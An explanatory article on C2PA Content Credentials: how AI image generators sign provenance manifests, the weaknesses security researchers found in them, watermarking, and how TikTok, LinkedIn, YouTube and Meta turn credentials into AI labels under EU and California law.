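# C2PA Content Credentials in AI image generators and on social platforms

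## What is a Content Credential, and what can it prove?

Content Credentials are signed records, attached to an image, video or audio file, that describe the file's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it afterwards. Adobe Firefly, OpenAI's image models and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator attach them to the images they generate, and social platforms including TikTok and LinkedIn use them to find and label AI-generated posts. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the open standard for these records, and "C2PA" can refer to either the coalition or the standard.

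Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021 (C2PA, 2021). It is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, which hosts standards work within the Linux Foundation. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta joined its steering committee in 2024 and TikTok joined in July 2026, according to C2PA's list of announcements, so several of the companies that steer the standard also build image generators or run social platforms. C2PA writes the specification, and the Content Authenticity Initiative, a separate membership community led by Adobe, promotes the standard. The initiative's *5,000 members* lists its goals as wider adoption, media literacy and work with policymakers.

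### From the generator to the file

When an image generator that follows the C2PA standard makes a picture, it also produces a block of data called a manifest. "Content Credential" is the non-technical name for a manifest. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, divides a manifest into assertions, which are individual statements about the file; a claim that ties the assertions together; and a signature on the claim.

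The software writes the assertions first. One of them has to describe an action, in this case "created". The action is accompanied by a digital source type, a code from a vocabulary that the press-standards body IPTC maintains. The code for a generative model's output is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"; C2PA's implementation guidance gives the example of a video generated from a text prompt. This code matters most for AI labelling because it is a machine-readable statement that a model made the picture. Other assertions can hold a thumbnail, or list the prompt or a seed image as an input.

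The software then computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that will almost certainly change if even one bit of the hashed data changes. It adds the hash to the manifest as a second required assertion, called the "hard binding". The hash cannot cover the entire file, because the manifest will be inside the file and cannot contain a hash of itself. The standard therefore lets the software leave certain stretches of bytes, known as the exclusion range, out of the hash.

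The signer, normally the company that runs the generator and not the person who typed the prompt, then signs the claim with a private key. The matching certificate uses X.509, the format secure websites use, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities entitled to issue such certificates. An outside service can add a trusted timestamp as evidence that the manifest existed at a given time. Finally, the software embeds the manifest in the image file. If a designer later crops the image in a compatible editor and exports it, the editor adds a new manifest that identifies the earlier version as its parent.

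### Reading, displaying and preserving

When the image reaches a social platform, the platform can read the manifest, display information based on it, and preserve it in the copy that other people see. It can read the manifest without displaying anything from it, or display information without preserving the manifest.

Reading a Content Credential means finding its manifest and testing it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), breaks validation into steps: confirming that the file holds a signed manifest, checking that the signer's certificate is valid and on a trust list, then hashing the file again and comparing the result with the hash in the manifest. A server can do all of this without any viewer knowing. A platform could also skip these checks and read a code for the file's source from ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone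 can edit.

Viewers notice how a platform displays a credential. It may show the Cr icon, or an AI label in its own wording that doesn't mention a credential. The icon is a small pin that, according to C2PA's *Introducing Official Content Credentials Icon* (2023), opens a summary of the file's maker, tools and edits. Young and colleagues shared one image, made with Microsoft Designer in February 2026, across several sites. LinkedIn showed the Cr icon automatically. In the screenshots from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label followed the uploader's own declaration that the post was AI-made. This is only one example, but it illustrates how much display can vary for the same file.

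Preserving means that the copy the platform serves still carries the manifest, so that someone who downloads it can check it elsewhere. Platforms commonly resize and recompress uploads, which changes the bytes, so the original manifest would fail the hash comparison even if the platform copied it exactly. To preserve the record, the platform has to sign a new manifest that records the resizing and points to the old one. A platform can read a credential and label the post correctly but still serve a file with no manifest. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let users download the complete manifest, including where in the picture an edit occurred.

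### What a valid credential establishes

If every check passes, a viewer has good grounds to believe that the holder of a particular key signed these statements and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. C2PA (2025), in a paper on common questions about the standard, says explicitly that credentials do not indicate whether the statements are true. A validator checks that the data is well-formed, untampered with and from a trusted signer, so whether to trust the content depends on whether the viewer trusts the signer.

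An AI company that signs its own output on its own servers is in a fairly strong position to vouch for it. The company knows that its model made the picture and has little reason to pretend otherwise. Cameras are harder to secure because the signing key sits in a device that an attacker can physically access. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device cannot support high-confidence results unless its maker builds in a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware.

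Even an accurate credential can mislead. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, study co-chair Jessica Young gives the example of a genuine photograph of a stadium where 80% of the crowd is cheering for the home team. An away supporter who wants people to think the crowd is fake uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a person in the corner, and the tool accurately signs the image as AI-modified. If a site then labels the image only as "AI", it helps the supporter discredit a real photograph. The study calls this a "reversal" attack and suggests showing the edited region and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the change matters.

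A missing credential is evidence of almost nothing. By July 2026, the crawler behind IPTC's running count, *C2PA content credentials*, had found manifests in 15 of the 6,845 images it had checked (0.22%). Nearly all genuine photographs lack a credential, as do AI images from tools that never sign and images whose owners removed the manifest. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a checker could deter removal only by treating a missing credential as suspicious in itself, which requires credentials on all content, synthetic or not. At the rate IPTC found, such a checker would flag almost every image.

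### The 2026 security critique

Some security researchers doubt that the standard delivers even the narrow guarantee. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media: Why the C2PA Specifications Fall Short* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) includes the first use of formal methods, meaning mathematical checks of a protocol's logic, on C2PA's core protocols. The researchers are from the company Hacker Factor, the US National Security Agency and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County.

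The researchers read the specifications as making only two security guarantees. A conforming validator can detect tampering with the credentials, and it can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range. They call the second guarantee "weak file integrity". Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put location data in the exclusion range, presumably so that owners could remove it later for privacy. The researchers changed the location in a signed photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning.

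Other findings cut deeper:

- The signed data contains no reference to the trusted timestamp, so an attacker can replace the timestamp without detection.
- Validators do not have to check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid. Another conforming validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
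- An image from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had touched the file. The researchers put such failures down partly to expired certificates.
- C2PA's conformance programme, which lists approved products, relies largely on what the makers report about themselves.

They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

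C2PA's 2025 paper came out seven months before the critique but addresses some of the same issues. C2PA recommends that signing software fetch the certificate's revocation status and store it in the manifest, or add it later if the device was offline. A timestamp added while the certificate is still valid keeps the manifest valid after the certificate expires. The paper also presents the conformance programme as a source of accountability, with security levels written into each signer's certificate. C2PA's implementation guidance gives a security reason for exclusion ranges. The alternative, listing the bytes that the hash does cover, let attackers add material that altered the content without changing the hash.

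This disagreement is partly about goals. The guidance is mainly meant to protect what people see and hear, while the critics want every bit of the file protected, including metadata. The critics seem to have the stronger argument on revocation, since a recommendation to the signer does little good if the validator can ignore the answer. C2PA (2026) announced changes to validation and tamper detection in version 2.3, and Golaszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this version and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

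The location trick matters little for AI labels, because the digital source type is one of the signed assertions and is not in the exclusion range. Revocation matters more, since someone with a compromised camera key can sign an AI image as a photograph. But a person who only wants to avoid an AI label needs none of these attacks, because they can delete the manifest.

### Losing the record and recovering it

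Deleting a Content Credential takes no skill. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest, as is a copy re-encoded by an ordinary program. This loss, called stripping, is often unintentional. C2PA warns in its guidance that platforms without support for the standard routinely remove or corrupt metadata when they produce their own versions of a file.

Under the C2PA standard, a second copy of the manifest can be kept in a database called a manifest repository, so that a checker can recover it if the file has lost its own. The checker can find this copy using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark hides an identifier in the pixels, which the checker extracts and looks up in the repository. A fingerprint doesn't change the picture. Software computes it from the image's appearance and searches for a close match. Because close matches can be wrong, C2PA recommends that a person review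 the results of a fingerprint search. The guidance also describes using both methods together. The generator stores a fingerprint in the manifest, so if someone copies the watermark onto a different picture, the fingerprints won't match. A Content Credential that can be recovered by either method is called "durable".

Watermarks and signatures complement each other because, as Susser and colleagues put it, a signature should break when someone alters the document, whereas an AI watermark should survive the alteration. OpenAI now uses Google's SynthID watermark alongside its manifests, and TikTok has a watermark of its own. But adding both layers to a file is not enough if neither check takes account of the other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that one file can pass both checks while carrying a valid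 manifest that asserts human authorship and a watermark that points to AI.

The Microsoft study makes the most detailed case for linking manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Young and colleagues assume that a company generates and signs an image in a secure cloud, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint, and cross-references all of these to a stored manifest. They then list 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 give high confidence. In 16 of them, the embedded manifest is present and matches the file. In the other four, the manifest is missing or fails to match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does match. None of the high-confidence results relies on a fingerprint, though Young and colleagues consider fingerprints useful for manual investigation.

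The watermark route gives full confidence only when someone has removed the manifest and left the picture unchanged, because the stored hash has to match the file in hand. If a platform has recompressed the image, the watermark may well survive and lead to the right manifest, but the hashes will differ. The study classes such results as low confidence and advises against showing them to the public, who might trust them too much. For many images on social media, then, a watermark can give an investigator a useful lead but can't restore the original guarantee.

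The 60 cases are also theoretical. They come from a company that co-founded C2PA and don't show how often each case occurs. They are based on the assumption that the checker can find and query a repository. C2PA specifies how to query one but runs no central repository. In its 2025 paper, C2PA said that decentralised lookup, which would let a checker discover the right service, was still under discussion.

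## Which AI tools attach Content Credentials to what they make?

A checker can recover a lost manifest only if the generator wrote one, and in 2025 most image generators didn't. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI were the best-known exceptions. All three started voluntarily, in 2023 or early 2024, and each has since changed what it writes into its files. Since August 2026, EU law has required AI companies to mark what their systems generate.

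### Adobe Firefly

Adobe opened its image generator, Firefly, to beta testers in March 2023 and promised from the start to tag what it produced. Over the next three years, Firefly images received a Content Credential automatically, while creators using apps such as Photoshop decided whether to add one when they exported a file. In those apps, a credential mainly let creators claim credit for their work. It could include their contact details, linked social media accounts and a rough outline of the editing, according to Adobe's *Content Credentials*, a help page that was current in January 2026. The page described AI disclosure from apps other than Firefly as a future feature.

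Creators could keep the credential in the file, publish it to Adobe's public cloud, or do both. Keeping it only in the file is more private, while a copy in the cloud lets Adobe's Inspect tool recover a stripped credential by searching for similar images.

In August 2026 Adobe made the AI part of the record compulsory. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* describes a rollout across Creative Cloud (the family of apps that includes Photoshop), Document Cloud, Firefly and the company's marketing software. When someone uses a qualifying generative tool to create or change an image, video, audio clip or text, the app now attaches a manifest in the background. It can record:

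- the application and the AI model;
- whether the model generated the whole file or modified it;
- the date and time;
- an identifier for that particular use of generative AI.

Users can't switch off Adobe's Content Credentials for generative AI, which also cover other companies' models when they run inside an Adobe app. Adobe attributes the change to new transparency laws, including the EU AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act. AI-powered features that aren't generative are exempt. Adobe adds no visible label, though users can add their own. The change doesn't apply to older files, so an AI-edited picture from July 2026 may have no record even though a Firefly image from the same day has one.

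The information that remains optional is mainly about the creator, since Adobe's list of automatic fields doesn't include a name. Because the AI record is now automatic, a site may label a real photograph simply as "AI", as in the stadium example, even if the photographer only used a generative tool to remove a lamp post. Adobe leaves labelling to the platforms and directs customers who find an unexpected label on a post to the platform's support pages.

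### Microsoft: Bing Image Creator, Designer and Paint

At its Build conference in May 2023, Microsoft promised that Bing Image Creator and Designer would sign their images with the C2PA standard within months. That autumn, it introduced credentials in Bing Image Creator that recorded that AI had made the image and when. It said Designer and Paint would follow, and both have. The Designer image that Young and colleagues posted to several platforms in February 2026 carried a credential, and Microsoft tells users that Paint adds C2PA metadata to AI-generated images.

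Microsoft lets users choose whether to add a visible mark. In Designer, they can add a watermark to images they alter, and Paint has a setting (never, always, or ask every time) for adding a small Copilot logo in the bottom right corner.

Paint also adds an invisible watermark. *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks* (Li, 2026) describes the process, based on reverse engineering the software. On Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models, Paint can generate images locally, but it first sends the prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation. The server returns a moderated prompt and a GUID, a 16-byte identifier. After the local model generates the image, a component called Watermarker.dll hides the GUID in the pixels. It adds a fixed byte before the GUID and a checksum after it, for a total of 144 bits, and must embed each bit at least three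 times. If this step fails, Paint shows an error instead of the image. Paint adds the watermark even if the user turns off the Copilot logo.

The Photos app does much the same, although CyberInsider's account of the findings notes that Photos can apparently continue if the watermark fails. In one example that Li captured, the same GUID also appeared in Paint's manifest, next to the algorithm name "com.microsoft.invismark.1". This name matches *InvisMark*, a watermark that Microsoft researchers Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed to establish the provenance of AI images. They reported that over 97% of the hidden bits survived various manipulations. The name alone doesn't establish that Paint uses the method in the paper.

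An ordinary reason to put one identifier in both places is that it could let a checker recover a lost manifest through the watermark. But the discovery also led to claims about surveillance. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026) warned readers that the code "can point straight back to you personally".

Li's analysis established that a Microsoft server issues the identifier and that Paint embeds it, but not that the identifier can be used to trace a user. The GUID seems to be new for each generation, as CyberInsider points out, so two pictures by the same person would not share one. Linking a picture to a person would require records that connect the GUID to an account or a device. Microsoft could keep such records, because the request passes through its server, but analyzing the software on a PC can't show what the company stores. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft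 Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* also warns against confusing this GUID with the GDID, a separate Microsoft identifier tied to a device. The article mentions a theory that Microsoft added the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, but this is conjecture, and the Act doesn't require a different number for each prompt.

### OpenAI: from DALL-E 3 to the 2026 package

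OpenAI began adding manifests to DALL-E 3 images in February 2024, both in ChatGPT and through its API, which lets other developers build on its models. In examples OpenAI published, the manifest increased the size of a PNG file from the API by 3%, a WebP file from the API by 5%, and a WebP file from ChatGPT by 32%.

By May 2026, OpenAI had extended Content Credentials to its later image models and to its video generator, Sora. The company joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, but some press accounts wrongly say it joined in May 2026, possibly because OpenAI mentioned the seat in an announcement that month without giving a date.

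In 2025, some versions of Sora and some ways of downloading its videos produced files without credentials. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues found a verifiable manifest in a video they had made with Sora 2 through the API (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). OpenAI had already closed the Sora website and app on 26 April and planned to close the API on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring Sora back.

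DALL-E 3 is no longer available in the API either. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists its shutdown date as 12 May 2026, and by November OpenAI was directing developers who used its older image models to the gpt-image-2.6 series.

On 19 May, a week after that shutdown, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it had joined the list of generators that C2PA's conformance programme recognises, which should make it easier for platforms to trust its manifests. It had also started adding Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, the API and its coding tool Codex. It previewed a public website where anyone can upload an image and check it for Content Credentials or a SynthID watermark.

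The checking tool only looks for signals from OpenAI. When Rijsbosch and colleagues gave it images from Google's Gemini and from Runway, it found nothing, although both contained a SynthID watermark. OpenAI advises against drawing any conclusion if the tool finds no signal. A positive result doesn't identify who made the image.

On 31 July OpenAI added SynthID to supported audio, let the public tool check audio files, and gave developers a way to run the checks from their own software. On 5 October it announced an extension to text in the EU, to comply with the AI Act. A table of signals in OpenAI's help pages, published in August, lists both a manifest and a watermark for images but only a watermark for audio, and it has no entry for video. The page doesn't describe any setting for turning the signals off. Users can ask for a visible watermark on an image in the prompt.

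### The rest of the field

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) surveyed 50 image generators before the EU rules applied. Ten belonged to companies that run their own models, such as OpenAI and Midjourney. Another 15 were apps and websites built on a named outside model, 15 sold a model under their own brand without saying whose it was, and ten were systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-source models. All but the Hugging Face systems came from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store.

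The researchers made at least two images with each system. One prompt was neutral ("A PhD student") and the other asked for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched each image's metadata for signs that it was AI-generated, ran C2PA's checking tool and two public watermark detectors, and read the provider's documentation and any available code.

Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) had some kind of machine-readable marking. Five of those 19 marked only some of their images, and without them the share is 28%. Only five of the 50 systems used C2PA: ChatGPT, Firefly, Runway, Bing Image Creator and Le Chat, the assistant from the French company Mistral. The survey could have missed watermarks that have no public detector, unless the provider's documentation mentioned them.

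Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. One reason is that a company's marking doesn't automatically carry over to apps that use its model through an API. The makers of those apps would have to add a marking themselves, and the researchers point out that providers often want to offer customers images with no trace of AI.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act now requires providers of AI systems, meaning the makers of the apps or websites that people use, to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty doesn't apply to a company that only supplies the underlying model. The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the type of content. An explanatory passage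 in the Act lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of provenance, fingerprints and logging as possible methods. C2PA is one way to comply, but the Act doesn't require it.

The rules don't exempt open-source systems, and they are likely to apply to many companies outside the EU because people in the EU use their tools. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A separate rule, Article 50(4), requires those who deploy AI to create deepfakes to disclose this visibly.

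The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. The best evidence since August comes from a test during that grace period. On 21 September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues asked ten popular tools for a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down the street. Three tools could supply only one of the two, which left the researchers with 17 files. Before uploading the files anywhere, they checked each one's metadata, ran the Content Credentials checker, and looked for SynthID and OpenAI's own signals.

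| Tool | Files | Verifiable C2PA manifest | Other machine-readable signal | Visible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | Image, video | Yes | None found | No |
| CapCut | Image, video | Yes | None found | Yes |
| Gemini | Image, video | Yes | SynthID | Video only |
| Grok | Image, video | Yes | None found | No |
| OpenAI | Image, video | Yes | SynthID (image only) | No |
| Runway | Image | Yes | SynthID | No |
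| Meta AI | Image | No | IPTC digital source type | No |
| Kling AI | Image, video | No | "AIGC" metadata field | Yes |
| HappyHorse | Video | No | "AIGC" metadata field | Yes |
| Luma | Image, video | No | None found | Yes |

Fifteen of the 17 files had a machine-readable signal, and 11 files, from six of the tools, had a manifest that the checker could verify. These results are much better than those from 2025, but most of the difference could come from the choice of tools. Well-known generators already did well in the earlier survey, and the September test didn't include the small rebranded apps that did badly. Of the five tools tested both times, ChatGPT, Firefly and Runway had C2PA manifests in 2025, and Gemini and xAI's Grok have added them since. Adoption has therefore grown among the large companies, but it's unclear whether the small apps have caught up.

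Of the four tools without a manifest, Kling and HappyHorse write a metadata field called "AIGC", possibly in response to China's labelling rules. A platform that only looks for C2PA would miss this field. Luma's files had a visible watermark but nothing that the four checks could read, and the watermark alone does not seem to satisfy Article 50(2).

Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but an audit from early 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai. The September image still had no manifest, though its ordinary, unsigned metadata contained the IPTC code for AI-generated media. The code is machine-readable, so it may go some way towards meeting the marking duty, but whether it is "robust" enough is harder to say. In their 2025 survey, Rijsbosch and colleagues listed how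 to judge the adequacy of existing marking methods among the questions that the Act leaves open.

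## What do TikTok, LinkedIn and other platforms do with the credentials?

A manifest only helps viewers if the platform hosting the file uses it. TikTok and LinkedIn started using Content Credentials in May 2024. TikTok converts them into an AI label, while LinkedIn shows the Cr icon and lets people open the record behind it. YouTube and Meta also read credentials, along with other signals. The table shows what each company says it does, which isn't always what happens to a particular file.

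| Platform | Reading | Displaying | Preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Credentials on images and videos | AI label | Adds credentials to AI content made on TikTok, and a private watermark to uploads that arrive with credentials |
| LinkedIn | Credentials | Cr icon, with details on a click | Unclear |
| YouTube | Credentials that follow version 2.1 or later of the standard | AI label, often with the signer's name | Not covered in its pages on AI labels |
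| Facebook, Instagram and Threads | C2PA and IPTC metadata | "AI info" label on AI-generated posts, menu entry on AI-edited ones | Not covered in Meta's pages on AI labels |

### TikTok: automatic labels and a private watermark

TikTok already labelled videos made with its own AI effects before it could read credentials, and from 2023 it required creators to label realistic AI content. By May 2024, over 37 million creators had used its labelling tool.

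That month, TikTok began to read Content Credentials on uploaded images and videos and to label the AI-generated ones automatically, according to its *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024). It was the first video-sharing platform to do this. TikTok expected the number of automatic labels to rise slowly at first, since it could only recognise files that already carried credentials.

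TikTok also promised that over the following months it would attach Content Credentials to "TikTok content", and that they would stay on the file when someone downloaded it. By November 2025 the commitment sounded narrower. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) describes adding credentials to AI-generated content made on TikTok, but doesn't mention keeping the credentials of videos that already had them when uploaded.

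TikTok announced an invisible watermark for those uploads and for videos from its own tools, such as AI Editor Pro. It said the watermark was needed because videos can lose their labels when people edit them elsewhere or upload them again. Only TikTok can read the watermark, which should make it harder to remove. If a Firefly video loses its manifest on its way through TikTok, and someone downloads it and posts it again, TikTok may still recognise it, but a journalist or LinkedIn would have nothing to check in the same copy.

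When TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, C2PA (2026) reported that the platform had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. Eight months earlier, TikTok had reported labelling 1.3 billion videos.

Neither number measures C2PA's effect. The 1.3 billion combines credentials with labels from creators and TikTok's own detection models. C2PA attributes the 3 billion to a mixture of credentials, invisible watermarks, creator education and labelling tools. A video that a creator labelled by hand counts the same as one that TikTok identified from a manifest, and some of the hand-labelled videos probably date from before TikTok could read credentials. Estimating what credentials added would require knowing how many posts got a label only because of a manifest. TikTok may well have something close to this number, because its labels now show whether they came from detection,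 the creator or a TikTok tool.

The totals also have no denominator, so three billion could be most of the AI content on TikTok or a small part of it. The increase since November may mean that TikTok got better at labelling, or just that people uploaded more AI content. The units differ too, since the first total counts videos and the second counts "pieces of content".

### LinkedIn: an icon that leads to the record

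LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, introduced its version later in May 2024. Social Media Today reported that LinkedIn would add the tags automatically, using data embedded in the image. MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content* describes a small C2PA tag in the corner of the picture that users can tap for more information about the image.

The Cr icon on LinkedIn shows only that an image has a credentials record, although the press covered it as AI labelling. Adobe tells its customers that the icon appears there whenever an asset has credentials, so a photographer's signed picture can get the same icon as a Firefly image. Viewers have to click to find out which they are looking at. The advantage is that LinkedIn doesn't have to reduce a complicated editing history to the word "AI".

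In 2025 LinkedIn and Adobe made the icon more useful to photographers by adding verified authorship. Adobe's *Customization of Content Credentials* explains that creators can have a trusted partner verify their name and can ask AI companies not to train on their work. When they post the image on LinkedIn, clicking the icon shows who made it. A screenshot removes this information, so Digital Camera World's *New LinkedIn feature helps you prove authorship of your photographs* is too generous in comparing it to a signature that "can't be easily removed". The person who signed a photograph may also not be the one who took it.

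It's less clear whether images downloaded from LinkedIn keep their credentials. MediaPost reported that credentials remain on content after download, but its wording closely follows TikTok's announcement from earlier that month. That announcement was about TikTok's own plans, so the report is weak evidence about LinkedIn.

Microsoft described LinkedIn's experience in *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media*, one of five case studies released in November 2024 by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose supporters include technology companies and civil society groups. A manifest contains far more technical detail than most people want, so the engineers had to decide which parts would help. According to the case study, they also found that subtle changes in wording could alter how users interpreted those details. Microsoft treats media literacy as an important part of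 its strategy, which suggests that it doesn't expect users to understand the icon without explanation.

### YouTube: a label that creators can't remove

In 2024, YouTube began labelling videos based on creators' disclosures. Creators have to declare realistic content that they generated or meaningfully altered with AI, such as a tornado approaching a real city or a public figure confessing to a theft that never happened. They don't have to declare beauty filters, colour adjustments or animation.

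In a help page written before its 2026 changes, YouTube told viewers that it would also carry over a disclosure from a valid credential if the credential indicated that AI had made the entire video. Beneath the disclosure, an "Info from" line often names the credential's signer. Unlike TikTok's label, this lets viewers see who vouched for the information.

In May 2026 YouTube began automatically labeling videos when the creator hasn't declared AI use and its systems detect a significant amount of photorealistic AI content. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, a creator who disagrees can usually change the disclosure, but not if the video came from one of YouTube's own AI tools or its C2PA metadata indicates that it is fully AI-generated.

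YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, a help page for creators, states the rule more broadly, saying they can't adjust labels on "content containing C2PA metadata". If YouTube applied this literally, creators might also be unable to remove the label from genuine footage shot with a camera that signs its files. The narrower rule in the announcement is more plausible, because YouTube has a separate "Captured with a camera" disclosure for such footage, which is also based on credentials.

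It makes sense to treat a credential as harder to dispute than a detector's result. The result is a guess based on the pixels or sound, whereas the credential is normally a signed statement from the company whose model made the video. But the permanent label only affects creators who leave the manifest in place. If they remove it, YouTube has to rely on its detector, and creators can reverse that result. Keeping the credential therefore puts a creator at a disadvantage, which YouTube tries to limit by promising that the disclosure label alone won't affect recommendations or whether a video can earn money.

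### Meta: from "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta's labels originated in a dispute over a video that didn't involve AI. In 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour towards his granddaughter. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed in February 2024 that the clip didn't break Meta's rules. The board recommended that Meta label, rather than remove, AI-altered media that could mislead people, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025).

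That May, Meta started putting a "Made with AI" label on posts if the uploader had declared AI use or if an image carried industry-standard signals such as C2PA or IPTC metadata. Those signals indicate whether someone used an AI tool, but not whether the result could mislead anyone, which was the board's concern.

Photographers soon found Meta's label on real photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests by the photography site PetaPixel, in which using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label. Meta said that retouching tools and similar software had written industry-standard indicators into images with only minor AI modifications. The metadata was therefore accurate, but the wording of Meta's label was false for these pictures. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach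 to direct disclosure based on user feedback* describes the creators as surprised. Meta renamed the label "AI info" to cover content made or edited with AI.

Giving the label a vaguer name didn't remove it from retouched photographs, but Meta has since changed where it appears. According to Meta's current help page, "AI info" appears directly on a post when the signals indicate that AI created the content, and in the post's options menu when they indicate that AI only modified it. Meta can also require people to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio themselves, but not images, so it depends more heavily on metadata and its own detection for images.

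Hardly anyone seems to look for the extra information. From 1 to 29 October 2024, Meta counted over 380 billion views of the "AI info" label on Facebook and about 26 million "label actions", such as clicking to learn more. On Instagram, it counted over a trillion views and about 60 million actions. That is roughly one action for every 15,000 views. Meta counts a view whenever the label appears on the screen, so many viewers probably never noticed it. Even so, the ratio suggests that few people will see important details if a design puts them behind a click, as LinkedIn's icon does.

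### Missing AI content or mislabelling human work

These platforms have to decide how much AI use should trigger a visible label. A photographer might use an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from a real photograph, while someone else might use the same tool to put a gun in a protester's hand in another. The manifest for either photograph could accurately record that AI modified it. Meta's original rule would have labeled both "Made with AI", which is unfair to the photographer who removed the dust. Its current rule puts the information in a menu for both, so most people who see the protester will get no warning unless someone adds a label another way.

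YouTube's permanent label has a similar gap. It applies only when AI made the entire video, so it wouldn't cover a genuine speech with one fabricated sentence. The creator still has to disclose the change, and YouTube's detector might catch it, but the credential doesn't determine whether the video gets a label. Limiting automatic labels to fully generated files protects human work fairly well, but it leaves out edits to real footage, which can be more persuasive than fully generated video.

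A lower threshold would catch more of these edits, but it would also put an "AI" label on many ordinary photos, especially now that Adobe's apps record generative edits automatically. Besides annoying photographers, mislabelling may limit how many people see a post. TikTok said in 2025 that it would test a setting that lets people see less AI content, and that setting may rely on labels.

Changing the threshold can't remove both errors, because the label "AI modified this" doesn't show whether the modification matters. Partnership on AI recommended a better definition of "material" AI use and richer descriptions of content, whether or not AI was involved. In its own case study, *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure* (Partnership on AI), Google favours prominent labels when deceptive content carries a high risk of harm, but warns that a yes-or-no AI label can make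 people worse at judging what to trust.

Labels can also affect how people see unlabelled posts. Josh Becker, the California senator behind the state's AI transparency law, argued that visible labels imply that everything without one is authentic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) includes this warning in the case for revising the law. This is a serious concern for C2PA-based labels, which miss any AI image that has lost its manifest.

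### What the law requires of platforms

In California, all three acts become legal duties for large platforms on 1 January 2027. The legislature created the duties in a 2025 law, AB 853, and revised them in AB 2713, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large online platform must:

- detect whether content on the platform has provenance data;
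- provide an interface that reliably indicates whether this data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a device such as a camera, and that names the AI system or device;
- let users inspect the data, by displaying it, linking to a site that does, or offering the data as a download;
- avoid knowingly stripping system provenance data or digital signatures from content that people upload, view or download, as far as is technically feasible.

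AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) defines large online platforms as social media, file-sharing sites, mass-messaging services and stand-alone search engines with more than 2 million unique monthly users. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

AB 853 would have let a platform comply by offering the content itself as a download with its provenance data attached, but copyright owners privately raised concerns about piracy. In response, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) proposed letting users download only the data. The committee also proposed extending the ban on stripping provenance data to files that users download. Both changes are in the final law, and the second legally requires something close to what TikTok promised in 2024.

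A platform can sign a new manifest for an image it has resized, so it seems to have a weak defence if it argues, as it might, that preserving the credentials isn't technically feasible. Photographers get less protection because the law doesn't require platforms to keep or display personal information, so a platform could leave out a creator's verified name.

The law is also less clear about the threshold for labelling, because it refers to content that AI has "substantially altered" and AB 853 didn't define the phrase. Adding a gun to a photograph would surely qualify and removing dust presumably wouldn't, but many edits fall in between. If an edit qualifies, putting the information in an options menu, as Meta does, may not be enough, because it has to be "clearly and conspicuously" available.

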